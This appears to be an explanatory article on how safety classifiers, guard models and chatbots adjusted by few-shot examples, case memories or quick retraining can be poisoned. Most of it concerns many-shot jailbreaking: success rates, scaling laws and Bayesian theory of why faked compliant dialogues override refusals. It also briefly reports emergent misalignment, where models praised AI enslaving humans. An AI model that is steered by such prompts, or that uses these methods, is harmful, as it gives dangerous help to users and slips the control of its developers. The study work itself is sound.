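# Can inference-time adjustment of safety judgments be exploited by whoever supplies the examples?

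## What does it mean for a safety judgment to learn from examples?

A safety judgment is a model's decision or score on whether a request, response or action is acceptable. A chatbot makes one when it answers or refuses a question, and a content filter makes one for every post it checks. Developers have mostly set the standard for these judgments in training, so it stayed the same until the system's next release. Some newer systems can also adjust the standard after release, using a handful of labeled cases called adaptation examples. This is inference-time adjustment, since "inference" means running a trained model. The supplier is whoever provides the examples: the model's provider, an operator (a business or developer that builds a service on the provider's model), a user, or a third party.

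Adjusting a safety judgment with examples gives whoever supplies them influence over the judgment, which a dishonest or careless supplier can misuse. Supplying false, misleading or one-sided examples to a system that learns from them is called poisoning.

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on Amazon's cloud and does not want it to discuss investments. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a manual page for AWS's filtering service, describes how the bank can block the topic. The bank enters a name for the topic, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases, such as the manual's "Should I invest in gold?" The service checks customers' questions and the assistant's answers against the topic, and returns a fixed message when it detects a match.

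Each of those five phrases shows something to block. The form has no field for phrases that should pass, and AWS tells operators to keep exceptions out of the definition too. Bad samples could therefore make the assistant refuse ordinary banking questions, but would be unlikely to make it more permissive than it was before the bank added the topic. Microsoft sells a comparable service that also accepts negative examples, meaning text that should pass, so a supplier there can teach the filter what to allow as well as what to block.

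### Guard models, reward models and in-context learning

The bank's filter is a guard model or something close to it. A guard model is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the model it protects, that labels a system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines one formally. Its guard takes a set of policies and either a user's prompt alone or a prompt with its response. It returns a label and, if the content is unsafe, the policy it breaks. The surrounding system blocks an unsafe prompt and sends back a refusal. It discards an unsafe response and has the main model write another.

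A reward model scores responses by how well they match a set of preferences, instead of labeling them. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the usual formula, if two responses score *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers use the scores to train chatbots or to choose among candidate answers. When the preferences include avoiding harm, the score is a safety judgment.

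A language model can learn from examples in its prompt, called shots, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This is called in-context learning. If a prompt shows five posts labeled "allowed" or "not allowed" and then a sixth with no label, the model tends to label the sixth by the standard that the first five imply.

### Four ways to adjust a deployed system

An operator can write examples into the assistant's standing instructions, or a user can type them into a conversation. The examples don't change the model's weights, and their effect lasts for one conversation or for as long as the operator leaves them in place. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern.

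In hypothesis reweighting, a developer trains one network with many small output layers, called heads, that each give their own judgment. A few labeled examples then determine how much each head counts in the final score. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) personalizes reward models this way with one to five examples. The network's weights stay fixed. Only a short list of mixing weights changes, and it lasts as long as the system stores it. The hypothesis space, the set of judgment rules that the adjustment can reach, contains only blends of the heads that training produced.

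**A memory of past cases.** Here the guard looks up earlier cases and judges the new one by them. *Class-RAG* (2024), an early design, keeps one library of safe examples and one of unsafe examples, and retrieves the nearest entries from both for a language model to use in its verdict. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, leave the language model out of the verdict altogether. Their system, which they developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, works as follows:

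1. A frozen model turns a post into a structured summary that keeps the suspicious phrases word for word.
2. A second frozen model converts the summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar posts get similar lists.
3. The system finds the sixteen nearest cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each case has its own similarity threshold. If the post is close enough to meet it, the case casts one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post.

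Moderators change the policy by editing the library, without changing any weights. Each case keeps its vote until someone relabels or deletes it. Since at most sixteen cases decide any one post, a few wrong labels on cases similar to that post could change the decision, even in a library of this size. Lu and colleagues calibrate each case's threshold against a separate set of labeled posts before admitting the case, which helps as long as people labeled those posts honestly.

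**Quick retraining on recent cases.** *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in production at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. When staff confirm a new attack or a harmful topic that the guard misses, they compile a description and at least 30 examples. Language models expand this material into about 4,000 synthetic training samples, half harmful and half benign, and the system retrains the guard and redeploys it. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

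Retraining changes the guard's weights between versions, so it is not strictly inference-time adjustment, but the exposure is much the same. A few recent cases shift the guard's judgment within a day, and some come from outside the company, because Sangfor's staff draw on customers' feedback and security forums as well as their own test attacks. The expansion step also increases each case's influence. When 30 examples are expanded into 4,000 samples, each example accounts for roughly 130 of them. The effect is also harder to undo, because deleting a training example does not change the retrained weights, whereas deleting a case from a memory ends its influence. Each new round at Sangfor also starts from the previous version.

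Commercial services mix these methods. Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* tells operators to define an "incident" with a few examples. The service then detects similar content using a language model and a similarity search. The standard version needs at least 50 positive samples and trains a new model, which takes about five to ten hours according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. The choice between versions determines whether a bad example sits in an editable list or in a model's weights, though an operator may be considering only the waiting time.

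### Why operators want adjustable judgments

Businesses disagree about what their systems should refuse, often for mundane reasons. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard list of harms includes offering a refund. The paper also mentions medical services, which may want to filter sexual content without blocking discussion of anatomy. Needs also differ by audience. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for younger users on topics such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, and encourages developers to adapt them.

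Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, showed that an image's safety label depends on the policy as well as the image. Human annotators labeled the same set of images under five policies, and the share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. This range is wider than most operators would need, because Piao and colleagues deliberately made the two extreme policies counterintuitive (the strictest forbids a picture of a kiss).

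Norms also change within one community. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts, all concerning hostility between men and women, and one policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. A classifier trained on the old policy would have needed new training data for a fifth of the collection.

Learning from examples also helps guards keep up with new attacks. Before Sangfor automated its updates, its staff could handle three or four new threat scenarios a month, while variants appeared daily. Ming and colleagues report that the automated pipeline handled 14 of 15 new scenarios in two months. This considerable gain makes a return to frozen guards unlikely, even if the examples carry some risk.

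### Written policies and labeled examples

Operators can adjust a safety judgment without examples by writing a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight guard models that take a developer's policy and a piece of content as input, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. A video-game forum could use them to find posts about cheating. Because the policy is part of the input, the developer can revise it without retraining the models.

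More such guards followed in 2026. Mistral's Shieldstral takes the policy as a question in plain language, according to the Developpez.com article *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral, un système de contrôle de sécurité*. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a model that scores content against several categories of an operator's policy in one pass, fast enough for live chat. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to software agents, where the same action can violate one operator's rules and be routine under another's.

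These guards still make many mistakes. OpenAI measured 46.3% accuracy for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on a test with several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy, so the figure does not mean that the model misjudges half of all content. AdaGuard's mid-sized version reached 89.3% on its developers' own test set and 71.8% on the one from Hoover and colleagues. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy text.

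A guard that learns from labeled examples has to infer the rule that a written policy would state, and a few examples fit many rules. The bank's two sample questions about stocks and gold fit a ban on investment advice, but they also fit a ban on any question that mentions stocks or gold, including a customer's question about a gold credit card. Someone can find a false label only by comparing the example with the rule it should illustrate. A one-sided set of examples is harder to detect because every label in it can be correct.

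Written policies aren't safe either, because whoever writes the policy sets the judgment directly. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) point out in *Safety Through Reasoning* that a legitimate policy can contradict the categories a guard learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. A useful guard has to follow the policy in such cases, but it will then follow a bad policy just as readily. A written rule does have the advantage that a reviewer can read it and object.

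In practice people combine written instructions and examples. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) reports an experiment in which 37 non-programmers built personal moderation filters by labeling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting performed best, but some participants added examples to their prompts when they tried to refine them. What an operator calls a policy may therefore contain many adaptation examples.

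### Who supplies the examples, and whom they affect

The threat depends on who supplies the examples, whom the changed judgment affects, and whether the judgment becomes looser or tighter. Researchers usually measure loosening by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get through. They measure over-tightening by the false-refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses.

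An attacker's obvious goal is to loosen a safety filter, but making it too strict can also help them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes both goals in its threat model for Rapid Response, a retraining scheme that Anthropic uses in production. False alarms can block requests that mention a particular subject or company, and if they become common enough, the defender may relax the whole filter and let more attacks through. Both effects can also occur without malice. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) build a guard memory from users' reports of mistakes, and they warn that generalizing from a few reports can produce overly broad refusals or permissive rules with little evidence behind them. Users may also disagree with each other or report a preference as a safety problem.

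How widely a change applies matters as much as its direction. If a user mislabels examples for a personal filter, that user gets a worse filter, but the same labels in a shared memory would change what strangers can say or see. Even a change limited to one conversation can harm other people, because a user who loosens the assistant may leave with instructions for hurting them. Providers' rules on whose instructions a model should follow address part of this problem.

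| Case | Supplier | Whom the changed judgment affects | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | User | The user's own conversation, though others may suffer the harm | Loosening |
| Sample phrases for a bank's denied topic (AWS) | Operator | All the bank's customers | Over-tightening |
| Head weights for a personal reward model (Lee and colleagues) | User | That user | Either |
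| Case library of a social platform (Lu and colleagues) | The platform's moderators | Everyone who posts or reads there | Either |
| Guard memory built from reported mistakes (Kim and colleagues) | Users | Everyone behind the same guard | Either |
| Guard retrained on new threats (Ming and colleagues) | Provider's staff, customers and outside sources | All customers of the product | Either |

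## How do hundreds of examples in a prompt undo a model's refusals?

At the start of 2023, a typical language model could read about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could read a million, the length of several long novels. People could now work with whole books and codebases, but they could also fill a prompt with hundreds of examples. Researchers had already studied the effect of showing a model a handful of examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), from a project led from Anthropic, measured what happens as the number of examples grows.

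### The 2024 experiments

The researchers generated hundreds of compliant answers to harmful questions, using a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no training in refusing. They shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and added the question they wanted answered. The model being tested received all of this as one prompt, which attributed answers to it that it had never given.

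The basic attack needed API access, because chat apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation. Anil and colleagues point out that a third party could also supply the examples by hiding them in a legitimate-looking textbook that a user then loads into a prompt, but they did not test this.

One set of tests used requests for harmful help in four categories. Another used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy to measure how often the model answered as a person with that trait would. A third used 568 harmless questions and filled the prompt with examples of an assistant insulting the person asking.

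To count successes on the harmful requests, the researchers gave Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, a prompt with about 12 hand-labeled examples and had it judge whether each response was a refusal. It was right in about 98% of 2,000 hand-labeled cases. Claude 2.0 learned to make this safety judgment from the examples in its prompt, so the study relied on the same ability that the attack exploited.

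The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

In Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, the number of examples needed to undo refusals depended on the type of request. About eight examples were enough to produce insults in half of the responses, and 256 produced them in more than 90%. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still refused violent or hateful requests more often than not. The attack's success rate on harmful requests was still rising in the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Their summary, that 5 examples had no effect and 256 had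 a consistent one, slightly oversimplifies these results.

The team compared models from different developers on the psychopathy questions. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B give the psychopathic answer almost every time. The team left out Google's models, which did not expose the probabilities the analysis needed. The weakness was therefore not limited to one company's training. The comparison is weaker evidence about requests for dangerous help, because a harmless one-word answer to a questionnaire is easier to shift than a refusal to explain how to commit a crime.

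A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests. Many-shot jailbreaking again worked on Claude 2.0, with a higher success rate than the other techniques in the collection.

### The power law

The attack's effect grows with the number of examples in a regular way:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, P is the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over many questions. The minus sign makes the left side positive, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. The left side measures the model's resistance to giving the harmful answer. It is zero if the model is certain to give that answer, about 1 if the probability is 37%, and about 10 if the probability is 0.005%.

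On the right side, α sets how quickly the resistance falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that the resistance never falls below, however long the prompt. C is the intercept. When K is zero, C is the resistance with one example in the prompt, and the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where α is the steepness of the line.

In an invented model with K = 0, C = 10 and α = 0.3, every tenfold increase in examples roughly halves the resistance, from 10 with one example to 5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. Reducing it to 1 requires n^0.3 = 10, so an attacker needs *n* = 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 examples.

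Now suppose the developer doubles C to 20. The attacker needs 20^(1/0.3), or about 21,700 examples, ten times as many. This is an obstacle while prompts can't hold that many, but it may not last if the limit on prompt length keeps growing. If the developer instead leaves C at 10 and halves α to 0.15, the attacker needs about 4.6 million examples. Slowing the learning by lowering α is therefore a much stronger defense than raising the starting point, C, by the same factor, but ordinary safety training mostly raised the starting point.

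The law also helps explain why the attack seems to start working suddenly. In the invented model, the probability of the harmful answer is about 0.2% with 5 examples, 8% with 100 and 15% with 256. A tester who asked a hundred questions with 5 examples in each prompt would probably see no harmful answers and might conclude that the examples had no effect, although the resistance had already fallen from 10 to about 6. This is why Anil and colleagues measured probabilities, which change detectably long before harmful answers become common enough to count.

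The measure is limited because P is the probability of one exact wording, and a long answer can be worded in countless ways, each very improbable. On the harmful requests, measured resistance was still in the hundreds when prompts had enough examples to succeed about a third of the time. The law can therefore show how fast resistance falls, but it doesn't directly give an attack success rate. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024), which studied ordinary tasks, also found that this kind of probability measure is a limited guide to how well a model performs after seeing many examples.

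### Why the attack is hard to separate from ordinary learning

Anil and colleagues also tested six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. More examples in the prompt made the correct answers more probable, again following a power law. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. This fits a theory that models update on the contents of a prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would update on evidence.

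The similarity in the curves doesn't prove that the same mechanism inside the model produces both. If the same mechanism does, a developer can't remove the weakness without also damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which customers want. Agarwal and colleagues found that many examples in a prompt can override biases from a model's original training and work about as well as retraining it. An operator with an unusual but legitimate content policy needs this ability, because the examples have to outweigh what the model learned before.

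The team attacked models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones tended to have larger exponents, meaning they learned faster and needed fewer examples. In the invented model, raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the number needed from about 2,150 to about 320. The comparison covers only this 2023 family, whose models were all trained in a similar way. The result is a reason to expect larger models to be more vulnerable, but today's models have also had different safety training, and we can't tell from this comparison which effect is stronger.

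Adding another known jailbreak to the examples made the attack more effective at every prompt length tested. The combination lowers C in the law. In the invented model, halving C cuts the number of examples needed to about 210, a tenth of the original figure, so an attacker can quite easily cancel a developer's gains on the intercept. The combination did not work with every technique. A string of characters optimized to defeat refusals had a large effect alone but a much smaller one in prompts with many examples.

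Changing how the conversation labeled its speakers shifted the intercept but barely affected the exponent. If anything, the unfamiliar formats made the attack stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered them. Measurements inside the model showed that it identified the assistant's label within the first few exchanges. A filter that detects only the usual conversation format would therefore miss some versions of the attack.

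### Examples from other topics

When Anil and colleagues tested the attack on requests for help with deception, the examples did not have to be about deception. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but it worked about as well as with deceptive examples when they came from every category except deception. This makes the attack more worrying, because if the examples had to match the topic of the final question, someone who wanted dangerous technical information would already need a good deal of it to write them.

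For other topics, leaving out the target category usually weakened the attack, though its success still rose steadily with the number of examples. A varied set seems to let the model infer a general rule, such as "this assistant answers everything," whereas a set about discrimination also fits a much narrower rule. The bank's sample questions about stocks and gold were ambiguous in the same way. Anyone vetting adaptation examples faces a tradeoff, because variety helps an honest supplier teach a general policy but also helps a dishonest one loosen the model's judgment on topics the examples don't cover.

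Later experiments found that narrow examples can also have broad effects. They build on *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes retraining GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The retrained model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans.

*Emergent Misalignment Via In-context Learning* (2025) tests whether narrow examples can make a model broadly misaligned when they are placed in a prompt instead of used for retraining. Across three sets of such examples, three leading models of the time gave broadly misaligned responses at rates of 2% to 17% with 64 examples and up to 58% with 256.

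This doesn't necessarily contradict the failure of the discrimination examples, because the two studies measured different things. Anil and colleagues counted how often Claude 2.0 complied with requests on one topic, while the later study counted misaligned behavior of any kind in newer models. Also, more than four in five responses were unaffected after 64 examples. Still, an operator who supplies examples from one narrow area can't assume that the examples will affect only that area.

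The examples may not need to be harmful. A forum post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, describes filling a prompt with innocuous facts about a historical figure, none of which identifies the person on its own. With enough of these facts, a model from Meta's Llama 3 family began to take on that person's character. A reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would find nothing wrong. However, the post also reports that the method failed with three other sets of harmless examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. The effect is real but too unreliable to base an estimate of risk on yet.

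Anil and colleagues suggest that an AI agent, which acts on its own over many steps, could also gather harmful examples without an attacker. If its environment rewards it for cutting corners, the record of those rewards accumulates in its prompt and may lead it to continue despite its safety training. They report no experiment on this possibility.

### Harmful content or sheer length?

All of this assumes that models learn from the content of the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether prompt length matters more. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with various kinds of material and ended each with one of 50 harmful questions that models had refused to answer when given no examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

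The researchers first varied the number of examples while keeping the prompt length the same. Prompts with 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples all filled the 128,000 tokens, and the success rate followed prompt length more closely than the number of examples. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, which worked about as well, and better on the Llama models. Ordinary prose, meaningless placeholder text and a single example repeated many times could also weaken refusals. Mixing harmful topics did not consistently work better than using a single topic.

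In most of the models, the success rate peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again close to the maximum length. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple power law, although Kim, Lee and colleagues counted harmful responses, while the other team's power law describes probabilities.

These results conflict with the original account less than they seem to, because the prompts were different. In their main experiments, Kim, Lee and colleagues placed a malicious instruction before the examples, so they were measuring how well a model resists that instruction as the prompt gets longer. Harmful examples may add little when the instruction already pushes the model toward harmful answers. When the researchers paired harmful examples with a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, and weakened mainly near the maximum length. Anil and colleagues used no malicious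 instruction in their basic attack, so the examples alone had to overcome the model's refusals.

Length alone can't explain the earlier results. The discrimination examples failed where the same number of varied examples succeeded, so the content must have made a difference. The attack also worked on Llama 2 for the psychopathy questions, even though that model could read only 4,096 tokens, about a thirtieth of the length at which Kim, Lee and colleagues saw the success rate rise sharply.

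Their own test of a Llama 3.1 model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions supports this. Harmful examples made this model more likely to answer harmful questions, but it resisted harmless ones well. The finished version was better at resisting harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may have helped it resist harmful examples without making it more reliable in long prompts.

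The researchers offer another possible reason for the disagreement over varied topics. They took their examples from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. If models learn only from unfamiliar examples, the attack takes more work, because an attacker can't simply reuse public ones.

Hundreds of examples probably undo refusals through two separate effects. Harmful examples teach the model to comply, and long prompts also weaken refusals whatever they contain. Because of the second effect, even an honest operator who fills a long prompt with accurate, harmless examples could make the assistant easier for a hostile user to manipulate. Checking every label would not reveal the problem. The experiments only suggest this risk, because they put the hostile instruction before the examples, while a user's message would normally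 come after the operator's.

### Current models

The models in these experiments are now two to three years old and their developers have replaced them several times, so the 2024 success rates don't show how well a many-shot prompt would work on a leading model today. Anthropic had already introduced some defenses and warned other developers when it published the attack.

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposed a new defense in May. A month earlier, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) described an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that uses only a few examples. With ten examples, it succeeded 60% of the time, according to Intelligibberish's news report *Ten Examples and Two Words Broke GPT-5.4's Safety* (2026), although the older GPT-5 had resisted. In the 2024 tests, eight examples got harmful help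 from Claude 2.0 in at most about 1% of attempts, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the GPT-5.4 result by itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls Astra the company's most robust frontier model to date and describes two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts, half of them from an attacking model that had no part in Astra's training, and Astra refused these at high rates. In the second, an attacker adapts to Astra's replies over several turns, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI ran both tests without the additional classifiers that protect the public service, so the results reflect the model's own refusals.

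Neither test can replace the 2024 measurements. An attacker who converses with Astra has to work with its actual replies, whereas a many-shot prompt supplies invented replies in which the assistant has already complied. The card also doesn't break down its jailbreak results by the number of examples in a prompt. Astra's gains could mean that it learns less from harmful examples, or that it starts with more resistance and loses it at the same rate as before. OpenAI could distinguish these by testing the same requests with, say, 5, 50 and 500 examples and publishing the probabilities. If Astra had improved only in its starting resistance, the line through the results would be higher but just as steep.

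## Why can examples outweigh safety training?

Examples in a prompt can outweigh safety training even though they don't change the model's weights. One explanation is that safety training only makes harmful behavior improbable and doesn't remove it from the model, so enough examples can make it probable again.

### Examples as evidence

A language model learns from text by helpful people, rude people and criminals, and it can continue a conversation in the style of any of them. On the Bayesian account, it behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses about which kind of assistant it is portraying. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a safe assistant (S) that refuses harmful requests and a harmful one (H) that answers them. Safety training makes S far more probable before the model reads the prompt, and each example in the prompt is then evidence for S or H.

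By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after examples x₁ to xₙ is P(x₁…xₙ | H) P(H) / P(x₁…xₙ). The formula for S has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it. If the examples are independent of one another under each hypothesis, their joint probability is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(H | x₁…xₙ) / P(S | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(H) / P(S)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | H) / P(xᵢ | S)]

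The left side is the log posterior odds, which measure how strongly the model favors H over S after the examples. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which come from training. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable one example is under H than under S.

If the prior odds of H are 1 to 1,000,000 and each example is twice as probable under H as under the alternative, each example doubles the odds. Twenty examples multiply the odds by 1,048,576, which makes the two hypotheses about equally probable. The probability of H is about 0.1% after 10 examples and 99.9% after 30.

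The number of examples an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the prior probability of H shrinks, which puts defenders at a disadvantage. If a developer made H another thousand times less probable, the attacker would need only ten more examples.

Examples of refusal have a ratio below 1, so they move the odds back toward S. Whoever supplies the examples can therefore shift the judgment just by leaving them out.

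### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for a behavior such as politeness, and rate a model by the average score of the next sentence it would write. They describe the model as a mixture of two text generators:

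P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The weight w is above zero, however small.
2. The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative level, whatever the prompt.
3. In text sampled from P₋, each new sentence adds more than a fixed amount β, on average, to the log likelihood ratio in favor of P₋.

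Under these conditions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within a margin ε of that negative level, or below it. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β) [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

If w is one in a million, β is log 2 and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 25 sentences. This is slightly more than the 20 examples above because the goal is nearly complete control of the model rather than parity.

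In the proof, a prompt *s* changes the weight of P₋ in the mixture from w to 1 / (1 + [(1 − w)/w] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)]). Each sentence sampled from P₋ adds more than β on average to the log of P₋(s)/P₊(s), and at least one sequence of any given length must do as well as the average. For such sequences, P₊(s)/P₋(s) shrinks exponentially with length, so a long enough prompt can make P₋ dominate the mixture from any nonzero starting weight.

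Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common safeguards. If an operator puts a well-behaved text at the start of the prompt, the length that guarantees misbehavior grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the system writes *n* responses and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra log(n)/β sentences. In the example above, that is only about ten sentences for a thousand responses. In an ordinary conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, and the user has to write more to overcome them. A many-shot prompt avoids these refusals because the attacker writes both sides of the conversation.

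The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model with safety training. Nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, so they trained a copy to make disagreeable or anti-immigration statements and fed text from the copy to the original. For the disagreeable statements, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's answers, and the answers did change at roughly that length. A standard well-behaved opening delayed the change by about one sentence. They tested attitudes and judged each response by its first sentence, so the result doesn't show that three sentences would get the model to give detailed help with a crime.

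Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinctive, so each example of it becomes stronger evidence. Suppose training lowers the prior odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 but raises the likelihood ratio from 2 to 4. An attacker then needs about ten examples with or without the training. The estimates come from two behaviors in one model family, and the researchers leave the conjecture open.

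The theorem covers only behaviors that the model retains, so it doesn't rule out a safe model. A developer who completely removed a behavior would make w zero, but this is hard to confirm by testing, because a weight of one in a trillion looks the same as zero in any ordinary test.

The third condition can also fail. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence from each sentence may fade as the prompt grows, as long as the total keeps rising without limit. If the evidence fades in proportion to n^(−η), with η below 1, the total grows as n^(1−η), and the attacker needs a longer prompt. If η were above 1, the total would approach a ceiling, and a low enough prior would keep the model safe from prompts of any length.

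The second condition rules out a component that misbehaves after a few examples but recognizes a long run of them as an attack and starts refusing. A developer might be able to train a model to respond this way, and the theorem would not apply to that model. The theorem also does not cover a system that accepts only short prompts.

### Why the observed change is slower

The simple version of the account predicts that the model's resistance (minus the logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer) falls much faster than observed. With the same amount of evidence from each example, resistance should collapse once H becomes the most probable hypothesis. If H always gives the harmful answer, resistance in the case above falls from 0.67 after 20 examples to less than a millionth after 40, a factor of about 700,000. Under the power law that Anil and colleagues observed, with the exponent of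 0.3 used earlier, doubling the number of examples lowers resistance by only 19%.

Real examples are probably not independent. The fiftieth compliant answer adds little information beyond the first 49. Two research teams have tried to adapt the formula in different ways.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, multiply the number of examples by an efficiency coefficient, so that one example may count as, for instance, a twentieth of a full update. This stretches the curve but doesn't change its basic shape. To test whether the power law describes the data better, they compare four formulas: their own, the power law, a "bounded" power law that levels off at both ends, and an S-shaped logistic curve.

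They first trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, so they knew the correct prior. They then tested seven Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The table gives the typical error of each formula as a percentage of the average probability it had to match.

| Formula | Small models, whole curve | Small models, forecast from the first 5% | Llama and Gemma models, whole curve |
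|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic curve | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian law | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |

The Bayesian law was best at forecasting from the first 5% of the curve, which could help a developer who can test only short prompts. But when the researchers used the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average. On the Llama and Gemma models, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant.

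The averages also hide poor fits on harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian law's error was about 2% on the personality questions but 19% on the harmful requests. For one Gemma model, the error on harmful requests was larger than the average probability for every formula tested. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the estimated prior for harmful behavior, but with enough examples the harmful hypothesis still became almost certain. They conclude that the training changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of harmful behavior.

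In the paper's own estimates, however, the efficiency coefficient fell by more than half on all three personality tests and more than doubled on harmful requests. The evidence each example provides depends on both this coefficient and how differently the two hypotheses treat the example. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that harmful knowledge survives training than that training changes only the prior.

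In the small models, a modest amount of further training on one source shifted the prior without erasing what they had learned from the others. Larger models needed more training to shift it. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may spend too little computation on safety training, compared with the original training, to remove what the model has learned.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, change the shape of the curve by letting the evidence fade. If the *n*th example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), adding up N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). Their formula is:

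log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. The last term describes activation steering, in which a developer adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. The vector comes from comparing the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of answers. The strength of the steering is m, and its effect per unit is a. Because steering adds the same amount whatever the examples are, it acts like a change in the prior.

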